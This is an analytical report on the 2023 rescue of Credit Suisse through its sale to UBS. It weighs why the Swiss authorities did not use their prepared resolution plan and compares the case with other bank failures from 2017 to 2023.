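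Towards evening the authorities promised UBS a guarantee against losses, and the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, told the Federal Council there was a deal with UBS. Credit Suisse had not directly taken part in reaching it. Credit Suisse received a first draft of the merger agreement on Saturday, and its chairman, Axel Lehmann, learned only that evening that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion.

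### Sunday: from CHF 1 billion to CHF 3 billion

During the night, Credit Suisse wrote to the State Secretariat for International Finance that the terms were unacceptable. The offer was about CHF 0.25 a share, while the stock market had valued the whole bank at around CHF 7 billion on Friday.

Credit Suisse also objected to a broad "material adverse change" clause, which would have allowed UBS to withdraw if Credit Suisse's condition worsened significantly. The objection was serious because a bank's condition can easily worsen overnight during a run, and a sale that UBS could still cancel would not have reassured many customers.

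Officials met Lehmann on Sunday morning and told him that without an agreement with UBS, Credit Suisse would reach the point of non-viability and FINMA would have to wind it up. Shareholders would then have received nothing, so even CHF 1 billion was better for them. But the officials also suggested that a higher price was possible, which gave Credit Suisse a reason to keep refusing.

The Federal Council was willing to increase the state's guarantees if UBS paid more. It met the leaders of Credit Suisse, then those of UBS, while the chairman of the SNB and the State Secretary worked on the price. By then the negotiations were no longer secret. *UBS faces pushback after offering to buy Credit Suisse for $1 billion* (Förster, Henning and Nair, 2023) reported the offer and the resistance to it during the talks.

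The banks agreed in the afternoon that UBS would pay CHF 3 billion in its own shares, exchanging one for every 22.48 Credit Suisse shares, or about CHF 0.76 per Credit Suisse share. The price had risen by CHF 2 billion, partly because the state took on more of UBS's risk, and the increase went to shareholders who would have lost everything in a resolution.

It's hard to say how much the threat of winding up the bank contributed to the sale. FINMA's threat was credible because the order was ready for signature, and Credit Suisse gave in within hours. But both banks could see that the authorities badly wanted a sale before Asian markets opened, and both got better terms on the last day.

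At 5.47 pm, the Finance Delegation reported that it had approved the federal guarantees. Credit Suisse asked the SNB for another CHF 30 billion of ELA+, and that evening ministers, regulators and both banks announced the takeover at a press conference. In its announcement, UBS (2023) quoted Kelleher as calling the acquisition "attractive for UBS shareholders". In February, before the CHF 3 billion price and the state guarantee, the UBS board had thought an acquisition would not be attractive.

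### What would have happened without a deal

According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, there were three fully developed options on Sunday: resolution, temporary public ownership of the whole group, and a sale to UBS, forced if necessary.

On Sunday, when the banks had still not agreed on terms, the Federal Council seriously considered forcing them to merge. This would have required improvisation, because FINMA's resolution plan did not include selling Credit Suisse to another bank. The authorities considered the group too large and complex to transfer as a whole. According to the Financial Stability Board, even a sale through resolution would have needed an emergency decree to bypass UBS's shareholders.

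No law provided for temporary public ownership. The Federal Council had discussed it on Friday and set it aside for the time being, and the finance department prepared it shortly before Sunday in case the sale failed. The government would have had to create the legal basis by decree, take over the management and all the risks of a global bank, and still arrange large central bank loans. The government brought in the Federal Office of Justice, which checks whether government measures are lawful, at a late stage.

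Resolution was the most fully prepared alternative to the sale. FINMA had the legal power and only had to sign the order, and the emergency ordinance covered the loans. But the authorities preferred the sale, mainly because they doubted that a resolution would stop the withdrawals.

FINMA says it would have ordered the resolution if the merger had failed. The parliamentary committee could not establish what the authorities as a whole would have done, and concluded that they had apparently not agreed on a Plan B. Both accounts can be true, because FINMA's plan depended on the Federal Council for its loans, and the Council was still considering a forced merger and public ownership.

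Ministers also had little time to compare the options. They heard what each would cost only on Saturday, in a spoken briefing. The Steering Committee kept no minutes of its meetings from 17 to 19 March. The parliamentary committee found this understandable given the urgency, but the lack of minutes makes some decisions hard to reconstruct.

### What the emergency law had to override

The Swiss constitution allows the Federal Council to issue temporary emergency law only if an important public interest is in serious and immediate danger, ordinary legislation would be too slow, and existing law offers no equally suitable measure. The last condition is the hardest to reconcile with that weekend, because FINMA had a resolution ready under the ordinary Banking Act. The Federal Council judged resolution clearly less suitable, and resolution would also have needed an emergency decree for its loans.

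The sale, however, needed much more emergency law. On Sunday the Federal Council expanded the ordinance so that the merger could go ahead without a shareholder vote at either bank, if FINMA agreed. Swiss merger law normally requires both votes. Calling two general meetings would have taken weeks, and the Federal Council argued that the delay would defeat the purpose of stabilising the bank immediately.

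The authorities chose a sale outside resolution, so they could not use FINMA's power to act without the consent of Credit Suisse's shareholders and had to replace it with emergency law. UBS's shareholders were in a different position because their bank was healthy. According to the Financial Stability Board, no resolution authority has the power to override a buyer's shareholders, and the international standard does not provide for such a power. UBS's board could still refuse the deal, but its shareholders had no say. The Cyprus Mail reported that UBS later expected the takeover to reduce its assets and earnings by about $17 billion.

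Sunday's additions also created the legal basis for the loss guarantee and authorised FINMA to order Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds. The original ordinance had made the finance department responsible for measures on bonuses, and on 21 March the department suspended deferred variable pay at Credit Suisse. FINMA could approve the merger in place of the Competition Commission because existing law allows this when creditors need protection.

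The ordinance would have lapsed after six months unless the Federal Council sent parliament a bill to replace it. Parliament also had to vote on the CHF 109 billion of federal guarantees, though only after the government had committed the money. Année Politique Suisse's *Erklärung des Bundesrates, ausserordentliche Session vom 11. bis 13. April 2023* describes the special session, in which the larger chamber refused its approval. The refusal had no legal effect because the Finance Delegation had already approved the guarantees.

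### CHF 257 billion offered, CHF 168 billion lent

Accounts of the rescue differ widely on the amount of public support, partly because some count what the authorities offered and others count what Credit Suisse borrowed. The table uses the amounts from the parliamentary report.

| CHF billion | Offered | Drawn | Who carried the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency liquidity assistance | 38 | 38 | SNB, against collateral |
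| Facility for short-term liquidity shortages | 10 | 10 | SNB, against collateral |
| ELA+ | 100 | 50 | SNB, with a preferential claim in bankruptcy |
| Public liquidity backstop | 100 | 70 | Federal government, with a preferential claim for the SNB |
| Loss guarantee for UBS | 9 | 0 | Federal government, after the first CHF 5 billion |
| Total | 257 | 168 | |

The CHF 168 billion was all loans and equalled almost a third of Credit Suisse's total assets at the end of 2022. The bank drew the CHF 70 billion from the backstop on Monday 20 March, after the takeover was announced, so the sale did not remove the need for emergency loans. A resolution would probably have needed at least as much lending.

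The federal government committed CHF 109 billion through the backstop and the loss guarantee. To set the size of the backstop, officials estimated the most money that could leave Credit Suisse. They compared this with the bank's liquid assets and the SNB's other loans, and chose CHF 100 billion to leave a reserve.

Credit Suisse repaid the backstop loans by the end of May. On 11 August 2023 UBS ended the backstop agreement, and by then Credit Suisse had also repaid the CHF 50 billion of ELA+.

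### The loss guarantee and the fees

The loss guarantee covered a portfolio of Credit Suisse assets that UBS did not want and could not value properly in the time available. The portfolio made up about 3 percent of the merged bank's total assets. UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses on it and the federal government the next CHF 9 billion. For losses above CHF 14 billion, the two sides agreed only to look for a solution together, and any further guarantee would have needed a new legal basis and parliament's consent.

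UBS could claim money only after it had sold or otherwise closed out every asset in the portfolio, so any payment by the state would have been years away. The two sides signed the contract on 9 June, three days before UBS completed the takeover. UBS then reviewed the assets, decided that it no longer needed the guarantee, which had been essential to the agreement in March, and ended it on 11 August along with the backstop.

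UBS paid the federal government CHF 40 million for the loss guarantee. By the end of July, Credit Suisse owed CHF 214 million in fees and risk premiums on the public liquidity backstop, with CHF 153 million due to the federal government and CHF 61 million to the Swiss National Bank.

The terms of the loans explain this split. The government and the SNB each charged a risk premium of 1.5 percent a year on the amount outstanding, which accounts for CHF 61 million each. The government also charged 0.25 percent a year on the full CHF 100 billion, whether or not the bank used it, which comes to roughly the remaining CHF 92 million over four and a half months. A premium of CHF 61 million implies an average balance of about CHF 20 billion between 20 March and the end of May, so Credit Suisse must have repaid most of the CHF 70 billion within a few weeks.

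According to the financial news site Caproasia, fees and risk premiums paid to the government and the SNB totalled CHF 690 million. If this figure includes the CHF 214 million for the backstop, as seems likely, about CHF 476 million came from ELA+.

The federal government thus made a profit on its guarantees, but that does not mean the risk was small when it gave them. The Federal Council considered the loss guarantee more likely to cost money than the backstop, and in March neither the government nor UBS knew what the assets were worth.

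## Why the prepared plan was not used: the official reviews of 2023 and 2024

At the press conference on 19 March, SNB chairman Thomas Jordan said that a resolution would have been "anything but helpful" in such fragile markets. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that the failure of a global bank would have caused serious economic upheaval in Switzerland and abroad. For months, officials added little to these explanations. In September 2023, the Expert Group on Banking Stability noted that nobody had yet justified the decision against resolution in detail. It also noted that the finance department, the SNB and FINMA had not reviewed the decision together, and that outsiders could not tell who had made or influenced it.

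Officials and reviewers have given six reasons for not using the plan: the danger of panic among bond investors, doubt that customers would return, the missing law on the liquidity backstop, American securities law, the lack of precedent, and the presence of a buyer. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. Most of the evidence comes from three official reviews.

| Review | Evidence | On the resolution plan | On the sale |
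|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Group on Banking Stability, September 2023 | 15 interviews | Well prepared, but an open question whether it would have worked | Fewer execution risks |
| Financial Stability Board, October 2023 | Talks with senior Swiss, American, British and EU officials and with 13 large investors | Ready to carry out, with no material obstacle left | Supported financial stability, but exposed taxpayers until August |
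| Parliamentary Investigation Committee, December 2024 | 79 hearings, internal documents | A viable alternative, but risky | Appropriate in the circumstances |

All three reviewers had limitations. The Financial Stability Board wrote the standard behind the plan, so it was likely to find the standard sound. It also consulted the authorities involved, including the Swiss, before publishing, which probably made its facts more reliable but its criticism milder. The finance department, which appointed the Expert Group, was one of the authorities whose decision was in question. The parliamentary committee was the most independent and saw the most documents, but it had no Steering Committee minutes for the last three days.

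All three reviews concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan. Most of the disagreement is about whether it would have saved the bank.

### Panic among bond investors

The bail-in would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of bonds into shares, which could have spread trouble in two ways. The bondholders, mainly pension funds, insurers, investment funds and sovereign wealth funds, might have lost enough to get into difficulty. Investors might also have sold the bail-in bonds of other large banks or refused to buy new ones, making it harder for healthy banks to borrow. Three American banks had already run into trouble that month. A few days after the sale, Jordan told a German newspaper that a resolution at such a time could have triggered a global financial crisis.

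Even the amount the bondholders would have lost is hard to estimate. They would have given up claims of about CHF 57 billion and received the whole bank, with common equity of CHF 111 billion at book value. They would have broken even if the new shares had traded at about half their book value. On the Friday before the sale, the stock market valued Credit Suisse at around CHF 7 billion, a fifth of its common equity. At that ratio, the new shares would have been worth CHF 22 billion, and the bondholders would have lost CHF 35 billion.

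But Friday's share price can also be read as a forecast of losses. Investors valued the bank at CHF 28 billion less than its common equity. Subtracting that from CHF 111 billion makes the new shares worth CHF 83 billion, more than the bonds. Nobody could know on Sunday which of these rough figures was closer, and neither allows for customers who would have left because of the bail-in.

Most of the people the Expert Group interviewed about this risk, from foreign authorities and private institutions, thought a financial crisis was much less likely than the SNB and the finance department did. The Financial Stability Board found no sign that ordinary savers held any of the bail-in bonds. In July 2023 it also interviewed 13 large global investors, who said that most of the market had expected a resolution in which shareholders and bail-in bondholders would bear losses in the normal order. These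 investors saw Credit Suisse's failure as the result of its own long-standing problems, not as a sign that other banks were in danger.

These interviews are useful evidence against one version of the contagion argument, that a bail-in would have shocked investors who had never considered it. If large investors expected one, they had probably adjusted their holdings or at least thought about what to do. But the interviews took place four months later, when everyone knew that the markets had calmed down. Thirteen investors is also a small sample, and it may not have been typical. Each investor could describe its own expectations, but a panic depends on what thousands of others do, including those who sell only because prices are falling. The foreign officials had spent years preparing for a resolution and had reason to believe in it. The SNB and the finance department had a decision to defend,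 although Jordan's warning about fragile markets was not hindsight, since he gave it on the day of the sale.

Market prices from that week provide evidence that does not depend on memory. On Friday 17 March, Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had a face value of CHF 16 billion but a market value of roughly CHF 5 billion, so investors had already priced in a loss of about two thirds. AT1 bonds are riskier than bail-in bonds, so these prices do not show what holders of bail-in bonds expected, but they do suggest that large losses would not have come as a complete surprise.

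The sale also gave some support to the SNB's view that losses at one bank can unsettle the market for others. It wiped out Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, and the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the EU's Single Resolution Board all had to issue statements to reassure investors in similar bonds. However, part of the alarm was probably about bondholders losing everything while shareholders were paid. In a resolution, the shareholders would have received nothing.

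The Expert Group itself concluded that nobody can reliably predict whether such an upheaval would become a global crisis. It also thought a more pessimistic view than its interviewees' was justifiable. This seems right. The officials' fear of contagion was reasonable, but they have published little evidence for how likely they thought contagion was.

### Customers who might not have come back

In April 2023 FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, gave a different reason. He said the bank that reopened on Monday would still have been Credit Suisse, and he had little doubt that a resolution would have further damaged its reputation. The new capital and central bank loans would have helped, but customers might not have regained confidence quickly enough.

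This objection is more serious than the fear of panic because it concerns the purpose of the plan. A bail-in adds capital, and Credit Suisse had not officially been short of capital. At the end of 2022, after customers had withdrawn more than CHF 100 billion in one quarter, its CET1 ratio was still well above the required 10 percent. Raising the ratio to 44 percent would not obviously have brought back customers who had left because of the scandals and the changes of management. UBS had a name that customers already trusted, which extra capital could not provide. The Financial Stability Board noted that in several of the spring 2023 bank failures, a takeover by a large bank that looked strong seemed to have been important in restoring confidence.

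There is also a reasonable case that resolution could have restored trust. Investors distrusted the bank partly because they doubted the quality of its reported capital, and another CHF 73 billion would have resolved those doubts. FINMA had also identified a possible new chief executive to run Credit Suisse after resolution, and planned to close or sell much of the investment bank, the source of many of the losses. The extra capital could have paid for several years of restructuring.

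No global bank had been through such a resolution, so the authorities had no experience to consult. They can be criticised for the timing, though. The SNB had raised much the same doubt in December 2022, which gave them three months to decide whether they believed in the plan, and they went into the weekend without having decided.

### The missing backstop

In the view of the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, the crucial weakness in how Swiss banking rules developed after 2015 was that the Federal Council was slow to introduce the public liquidity backstop. The Federal Department of Finance acknowledges that such a backstop can be critical to keeping a systemically important bank in business.

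However, this does not explain why the authorities chose the sale over the resolution. The ordinance had created the legal basis by Thursday evening. The Expert Group also found that all the options, including the sale and public ownership, needed large central bank loans, federal guarantees and emergency law, so these shared needs cannot explain the choice.

The gap may still have influenced the choice indirectly. FINMA could only tell its foreign partners that the money for a resolution would very probably be available. Ministers had to take part in a decision that the law gives to FINMA, and once they were writing emergency law for the loans, they could also write it for a merger. A backstop also works partly by reassuring customers before they leave. The Financial Stability Board stressed that depositors and markets must know about and understand a backstop, but in March 2023 the Swiss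 one was a few days old and secret.

### American securities law

American investors held a significant part of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. Under American law, converting those bonds into shares counts as selling new shares. A company that sells shares must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Registration involves a prospectus, audited accounts that reflect the bail-in, and a review by SEC staff, so nobody can complete it in a weekend.

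The most likely exemption has three conditions:

- The company that issues the shares must be the one that issued the bonds.
- Only the existing bondholders may receive the shares.
- Nobody may receive a commission for persuading them to take part.

A bail-in at the holding company fits these conditions fairly well. But the SEC does not confirm in advance that an exemption applies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its American lawyers, and a court might later have disagreed with them. Even with an exemption, rules against fraud would have required the bank to give investors accurate information about the effects of the bail-in. The SEC's staff thought this information would be difficult to compile over a resolution weekend without earlier preparation. The Expert Group mentions similar legal risks in Japan.

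FINMA had worked on the problem with the SEC and the bank for months. It became reasonably confident that the exemption would apply and presented its approach to the other foreign authorities. Under Swiss law, a successful appeal against the restructuring plan leads to compensation but cannot undo the resolution. A legal mistake would therefore most likely have led to years of litigation and perhaps a large bill, but it would probably not have stopped the bank from opening on Monday.

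The sale led to lawsuits of its own, so litigation alone was not a good reason to prefer it. Its one clear legal advantage was time. UBS also issued new shares to American investors, but it had until the takeover was completed on 12 June to register them.

### The first of its kind, with a buyer available

No authority had ever put a global systemically important bank through a resolution, and the Expert Group plausibly inferred that this probably made the decision-makers more cautious. The sale was also unusual, since the government had to suspend shareholders' votes at two global banks by decree. But most people could understand a strong bank buying a weak one, while hardly anyone outside banking could have said on Monday morning what a bail-in meant for their account.

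The Financial Stability Board pointed out that a successful resolution would have shown investors that the international standard works. That benefit would have come largely in other countries and in later crises, while Switzerland would have suffered most of the damage from a failed resolution.

The lack of precedent would have mattered less without a buyer. FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that resolution should always be a last resort, used when no other measure promises the same stabilising effect. By that rule, the authorities should set aside even an excellent resolution plan whenever an acceptable buyer appears. The rule compares only how well each option would stabilise the bank, and leaves out the CHF 9 billion guarantee that the government gave UBS, the CHF 3 billion that went to shareholders, and the fact that Switzerland would be left with a single, even larger global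 bank.

Of the six reasons, the presence of UBS as a buyer explains the most. The doubts about markets and customers mattered because the authorities had a safer option than resolution. If the only alternatives had been bankruptcy or state ownership of a bank with more than CHF 500 billion of assets, those doubts would probably not have stopped the authorities from signing the resolution order.

### A sale as part of the resolution

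The authorities could in principle have combined the two routes, since the Swiss Banking Act allows FINMA to transfer a failing bank's business to another company. In the Financial Stability Board's rough outline of this option, FINMA would have cancelled Credit Suisse's shares, written off the AT1 bonds and other regulatory capital, and imposed some losses on the bail-in bonds before Credit Suisse went to UBS. Customers would have had the same strong owner on Monday as after the actual sale, and investors would have lost money in the usual order.

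FINMA had never planned for this, because of the group's size and complexity. Like the Single Resolution Board in the EU, it had chosen an open-bank bail-in, in which the group stays in one piece and receives new capital. If this failed, FINMA planned to deal with each company in the group separately and activate the Swiss emergency plan.

American authorities instead plan to move the subsidiaries of a failing global bank into a temporary company, called a bridge bank, and give the bondholders shares in it. The deposit insurer would run the bridge bank for a while and could sell it whole or in parts. The Expert Group thought that such a plan might have given FINMA more time to reduce the legal risks and arrange a merger. It also thought that the Swiss plan's inflexibility may be one reason the Swiss authorities did not use it.

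Neither variant would have been simple. A bridge bank is a new company, so its shares would apparently not have met the first condition of the American exemption, though there would have been more time to register them. Selling Credit Suisse to UBS during a resolution would still have required an emergency decree and imposed losses on at least some bail-in bonds, the step the SNB feared most.

Credit Suisse's size is nevertheless a weak excuse for not preparing a sale. In March 2023 the authorities arranged the takeover of the whole group in five days. FINMA had told Credit Suisse in December 2022 to prepare for a rapid takeover by UBS. So work on a sale and a resolution continued in parallel for months, but FINMA did not combine them into a single plan.

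### FINMA's power and the SNB's money

By law, only FINMA can order a resolution, but the Expert Group on Banking Stability found that the SNB has a de facto veto, because a bank in resolution immediately needs large loans that only the SNB can provide. The SNB has no duty to lend before or during a resolution and does not have to justify a refusal. The Expert Group concluded that in practice nobody can hold the SNB accountable for such a decision, because the law protects its independence and forbids it to take instructions.

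The agreements between the authorities do not solve this. They describe crisis management as a common area of interest and commit the authorities to close cooperation, but each authority still makes its own decisions and does not have to align them with the others'.

The SNB did not openly use its veto, and the Expert Group found that the SNB never called its lending into question during the crisis. The veto could still have influenced FINMA, which knew that the SNB, whose loans it needed, had doubts about the resolution. FINMA would have had to be bold to go ahead anyway. Because all three authorities later defended the sale as the best solution, the Expert Group thought outsiders could not determine whether FINMA could have ordered a resolution against the wishes of the other two.

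The Expert Group offered three ideas for linking the decision to resolve a bank more closely to the funding for it. First, FINMA could propose a resolution and leave the decision to the finance department, which would consult the SNB first. Second, before FINMA signed anything, the SNB could give it a binding promise of how much the SNB would lend. Third, bank supervision could move into the central bank, as it has in Britain, but the group worried that this would concentrate too much power in one institution and draw the SNB into political and legal conflicts. The first idea most closely matches what happened in March 2023, when elected ministers made much of a decision that the law assigns to a supervisor.

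### Was there a Plan B?

FINMA maintains that it would have ordered the resolution if the talks had failed. According to finews.asia's *Big Banks Rescue*, its executives later described the resolution as a "plan B" that was ready for signature on Sunday morning. The parliamentary committee, however, found no sign of an agreed fallback. It considered a resolution, temporary public ownership, a forced sale to UBS and even bankruptcy possible.

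FINMA's statement is good evidence of what FINMA intended, because the order existed and FINMA's chair had asked Sergio Ermotti whether he would run the bank. The statement is much weaker evidence of what would have happened, because the loans depended on others. On Friday the Federal Council was still asking for an alternative in case the merger failed. On Sunday, hours before the deadline, it seriously considered forcing UBS to buy Credit Suisse, so it had not settled on a resolution.

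The government's later account makes this more confusing. *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024), the Swiss Federal Council's formal reply to the parliamentary committee, says one must assume that, without the solution of 19 March, Credit Suisse would have become insolvent as soon as Asian markets opened. But if FINMA had been about to order a resolution with CHF 100 billion of guaranteed loans, the alternative to a sale was a recapitalised bank under new leadership. That claim makes sense only if a resolution was not certain to follow, or if ministers thought it would have failed immediately.

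If UBS had withdrawn, the Federal Council would probably have tried to force the merger first and accepted the resolution if that proved impossible. This is a guess, and it is hard to improve on without the missing minutes.

### What the foreign authorities wanted

The second conflict in the record is about the foreign authorities. The Financial Stability Board reported that the foreign authorities involved had confirmed they were ready to support the resolution and confident it could go ahead. Foreign officials told the Expert Group the same and said they would have recognised the Swiss order. They knew the plan well, and some were surprised and even disappointed that it was not used.

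The Parliamentary Investigation Committee describes the weekend differently. It was certain that the Swiss authorities felt their foreign partners expected a "liquidation" to cause a serious financial meltdown and were therefore pressing for a merger.

The English word "liquidation" is again part of the difficulty. The English summary uses it for FINMA's responsibility towards systemically important banks, where the German version by the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) has *Abwicklung*, or resolution. If "liquidation" also means resolution in the passage about foreign partners, the committee's account is hard to reconcile with the Financial Stability Board's. If it means bankruptcy there, the two accounts don't conflict, because nobody thought an ordinary bankruptcy of Credit Suisse would go well.

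The two accounts can also be compatible if the word does mean resolution. A foreign regulator can be ready to carry out a plan and still hope that it will not be necessary. The committee describes how the Swiss understood their partners, which is not necessarily what the partners said, and the participants did not always record these hastily arranged conversations in writing. The foreign specialists who had worked on the resolution for months also may not have been the officials whom Swiss ministers and central bankers telephoned that weekend. However, the Financial Stability Board says that the senior policymakers behind those specialists also supported the plan, so a difference in who was talking can explain only part of the discrepancy.

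The foreign authorities said they had been ready for a resolution only after the event, when saying so committed them to nothing. The reports that they pressed for a merger that weekend come only from the recollections of Swiss officials, who had already chosen the merger. On balance, the foreign authorities would probably have cooperated with a resolution and were relieved not to have to.

### "Rules for winding up big banks do not work"

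On 25 March 2023 the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Zurich newspaper, published an interview with Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, and quoted her in the headline as saying that she understood why many people were angry. The *Financial Times* reported on the interview the same day and wrote in its headline that she had warned that the rules for winding up big banks do not work.

The Expert Group found that the British newspaper had picked up the interview in significantly abbreviated form. That version spread internationally as the Swiss government's admission that the global framework had failed. The Irish Times' *Swiss regulators voiced concerns in 2019 about ability to save Credit Suisse* (2023) includes another passage from the interview, in which Keller-Sutter recalled asking her officials, when she took office, at what point FINMA would conclude that Credit Suisse was no longer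 viable. She was asking when to intervene, which presupposes a procedure for doing so. In its 2024 reply to the committee, the Swiss Federal Council proposed measures to ensure that UBS could be resolved in a future crisis, which would make little sense if it thought that resolution could not work. The headline is therefore poor evidence of what the government believed.

Lawmakers designed the Swiss rules mainly for a bank that has lost money, but Credit Suisse had lost its customers' trust. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the parliamentary committee found that the rules were not equipped for a crisis of confidence and focused too much on Switzerland. The committee also asked whether anyone can manage a major banking crisis without state assistance, which the law is meant to avoid. Global banks tend to fail when markets are already nervous, so if fragile markets are a good reason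 not to convert a bank's bonds, that reason will apply in almost every case where the plan is needed.

This argument shows that a bail-in alone would not have been enough, which hardly anyone disputes. It leaves open whether a bail-in combined with new leadership, a smaller investment bank and very large loans would have worked, and nobody has tried that combination on a global bank.

### Did the authorities lose their nerve?

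One can also conclude that the plan would have worked and that the authorities were too frightened to use it. No official review draws that conclusion, but the Financial Stability Board's findings support much of it. The documents were ready, and the ordinance covered the loans. Most outsiders the Expert Group interviewed thought the remaining risks could be overcome.

The international standard also expects authorities to consider bad market conditions when they choose a resolution strategy for a particular bank, so nervous markets in March 2023 should not have been a surprise that made the plan unusable. Either the planners had considered such conditions and the plan was still the right one, or years of planning had missed an obvious problem. The Financial Stability Board made a milder version of this point when it recommended that authorities learn more about how a bail-in would affect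 financial markets.

The weakness of this view is that a finished plan may still fail. The Financial Stability Board found that the authorities could have signed and carried out the order, but it could not determine whether depositors would have stayed. The people who were confident afterwards would not have had to answer for a failure. The Federal Council would have faced it on Monday morning with very few options left, so its caution was not necessarily a loss of nerve.

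Several people told the Expert Group that, because the plan was not used, some foreign supervisors now have less confidence that Switzerland would be able and willing to resolve UBS. If investors share that doubt, they have less reason to watch what the bank does with their money.

### The better of two workable options

The Swiss authorities say they had a workable plan and found something better. The Swiss Federal Council said that, for the state and taxpayers, the sale was the least risky and most cost-effective way to end the crisis of confidence. On this view, the years of planning still helped, because they gave the authorities an alternative they could threaten to use, and the higher capital and liquidity requirements had kept Credit Suisse operating through the autumn of 2022. The sale calmed the markets immediately, and the government's guarantees ended within five months without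 a loss.

The Federal Council wrote that the parliamentary committee agreed with this, preferring the takeover to all the alternatives and judging that it had the best ratio of costs to benefits. The committee is more reserved in its own summary. It calls the sale appropriate in view of the great uncertainty at the time, which is not quite the same as finding that the alternative would have been worse. It adds that the sale exposed weaknesses in the rules and raises competition questions for the longer term.

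The good outcome shows that the sale worked, but not how Credit Suisse would have fared after a bail-in. The state also took a real risk on the loss guarantee, even though it paid nothing in the end. If UBS had needed the full CHF 9 billion, the sale would look considerably less cost-effective today.

The authorities' position is still the most convincing of the three for the decision on that Sunday. They did not know whether customers would accept a resolved Credit Suisse, and they had good reason to think that customers would accept UBS. But their argument depends entirely on having a buyer. The Expert Group pointed out that if UBS gets into trouble, there is no other large Swiss bank to take it over, and a full bail-in would involve about CHF 100 billion of bonds, compared with CHF 57 billion at Credit Suisse.

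## Other failing banks from 2017 to 2023, and what decides whether a plan is used

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, ran out of cash in June 2017. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which handles the failure of large banks in the euro area, had prepared a plan much like FINMA's plan for Credit Suisse, and also dropped it. Authorities in Italy, Britain and the United States also dealt with failing banks between 2017 and 2023, usually within days. They often departed from their first plan, but were harder on shareholders than the Swiss authorities.

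### Banco Popular: a plan for the wrong kind of failure

Banco Popular headed Spain's sixth largest banking group, with EUR 147 billion of assets, less than a third of Credit Suisse's. Six months before its decision on the bank, the Single Resolution Board (2017) had adopted a plan for a bail-in at the parent company followed by a reorganisation. The planners had assumed that the bank would fail because it ran short of capital, but it failed because customers withdrew their money. The bank reported a loss of almost EUR 3.5 billion for 2016, and its insured deposits fell by a quarter between January and March 2017. On 5 June it turned to emergency liquidity assistance, and the Spanish central bank soon could not lend it any more.

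The Board doubted that a bail-in would restore Banco Popular's liquidity, especially as the bank had already pledged many of its assets. The Board switched to selling the bank, which EU law also allows during a resolution. It could do this quickly because Banco Popular had been looking for a buyer since April and already had a data room. The Board opened its own sale on 3 June. Two potential buyers signed confidentiality agreements the next day, and one made a binding offer on 7 June.

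The same day, the Board cancelled the shares and wiped out AT1 bonds with a face value of EUR 1.35 billion. It converted another EUR 685 million of Tier 2 bonds, which rank just above AT1 bonds, into new shares. Banco Santander bought the new shares for one euro, so the Tier 2 bondholders also lost practically everything. According to a press release by the Single Resolution Board (2017), the sale used no public funds. The Board later concluded that the shareholders and creditors would not have done better in an insolvency.

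A sale was not the chosen strategy in either the Board's 2016 plan or FINMA's plan, but the Board had a willing buyer and the legal power to carry out a sale, and the bank did most of its business in Spain.

### The Veneto banks: too small for resolution

Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, two lenders in north-eastern Italy, had assets of about EUR 34 billion and EUR 28 billion. They had made losses for years, and customers had withdrawn 44 percent of their deposits in less than two years. About 37 percent of their loans were non-performing, meaning the borrowers had fallen behind or seemed unlikely to repay in full. On 23 June 2017 the European Central Bank declared both banks failing or likely to fail.

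EU law allows a resolution only if it is in the public interest. The Single Resolution Board's *Notice summarising the effects of the decision taken* (2017) explains why Veneto Banca did not meet this condition. Other banks could replace its services within a reasonable time, it had few links to other financial institutions, and ordinary Italian insolvency proceedings would protect depositors about as well as a resolution. The Board came to the same conclusion about Banca Popolare di Vicenza, so Italy had to wind up both banks under national law.

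The Italian government then supported the liquidation with about EUR 4.8 billion in cash and up to EUR 12 billion in guarantees, according to the European Commission's *State aid* (2017), a press release approving the measures. The Commission expected the final cost to the state to be much lower than these amounts, because the state had a senior claim on whatever the liquidators recovered. Intesa Sanpaolo, a much larger Italian bank, took over the healthier business for one euro. Shareholders and junior bondholders lost their money, but depositors and senior bondholders did not.

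According to the European Commission's *State Aid SA. 45664 (2017/N)* (2017), the Italian authorities opened the sale on 18 June, and Intesa made its offer on 21 June. Intesa's conditions included public money for new capital and restructuring, and guarantees against legal risks. So Italy was already negotiating a state-funded sale two days before the Board ruled out resolution.

GlobalCapital's *All hail Europe's Goldilocks bank rescues* mocked the result, in which the banks were too small for resolution but large enough for state aid. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the Board considered the stability of the financial system, while the Commission accepted that the failures would harm the region's economy. But if a bank can fail the test for resolution and still qualify for state aid, the government can avoid bail-in, which could also have imposed losses on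 senior bondholders. The rules let the authorities in Italy avoid starting a resolution, so they didn't have to abandon one at the last minute.

### Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary

Silicon Valley Bank UK was a small bank that served technology and life sciences companies. It depended on its American parent for its computer systems, so it had little chance of surviving alone after the parent failed on Friday 10 March 2023. Customers withdrew GBP 2.9 billion that day, 30 percent of its deposits. Its total assets fell from GBP 11.7 billion to GBP 8.8 billion, and its cash from GBP 2.6 billion to GBP 335 million.

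The Bank of England had planned to put this bank into insolvency if it failed. Insured depositors would have received their money quickly, and everyone else would have waited for a liquidator. The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) describes how the plan changed over the weekend. At 11 pm on Friday, the Bank of England announced that it intended to apply for insolvency unless it received meaningful new information. Several possible buyers came forward, but only HSBC made a credible offer, and only HSBC asked for no public money or guarantees.

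At 7 am on Monday, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to transfer the subsidiary to HSBC for one pound. It also wrote off GBP 322 million of AT1 bonds and GBP 33 million of Tier 2 bonds. The American parent owned all these bonds and all the shares, so it bore the losses. Depositors kept full access to their accounts.

HSBC would buy the subsidiary only if the government indefinitely exempted it from British ring-fencing rules, which separate everyday banking from riskier activities. The exemption cost the taxpayer nothing directly, but it was still a government concession to HSBC.

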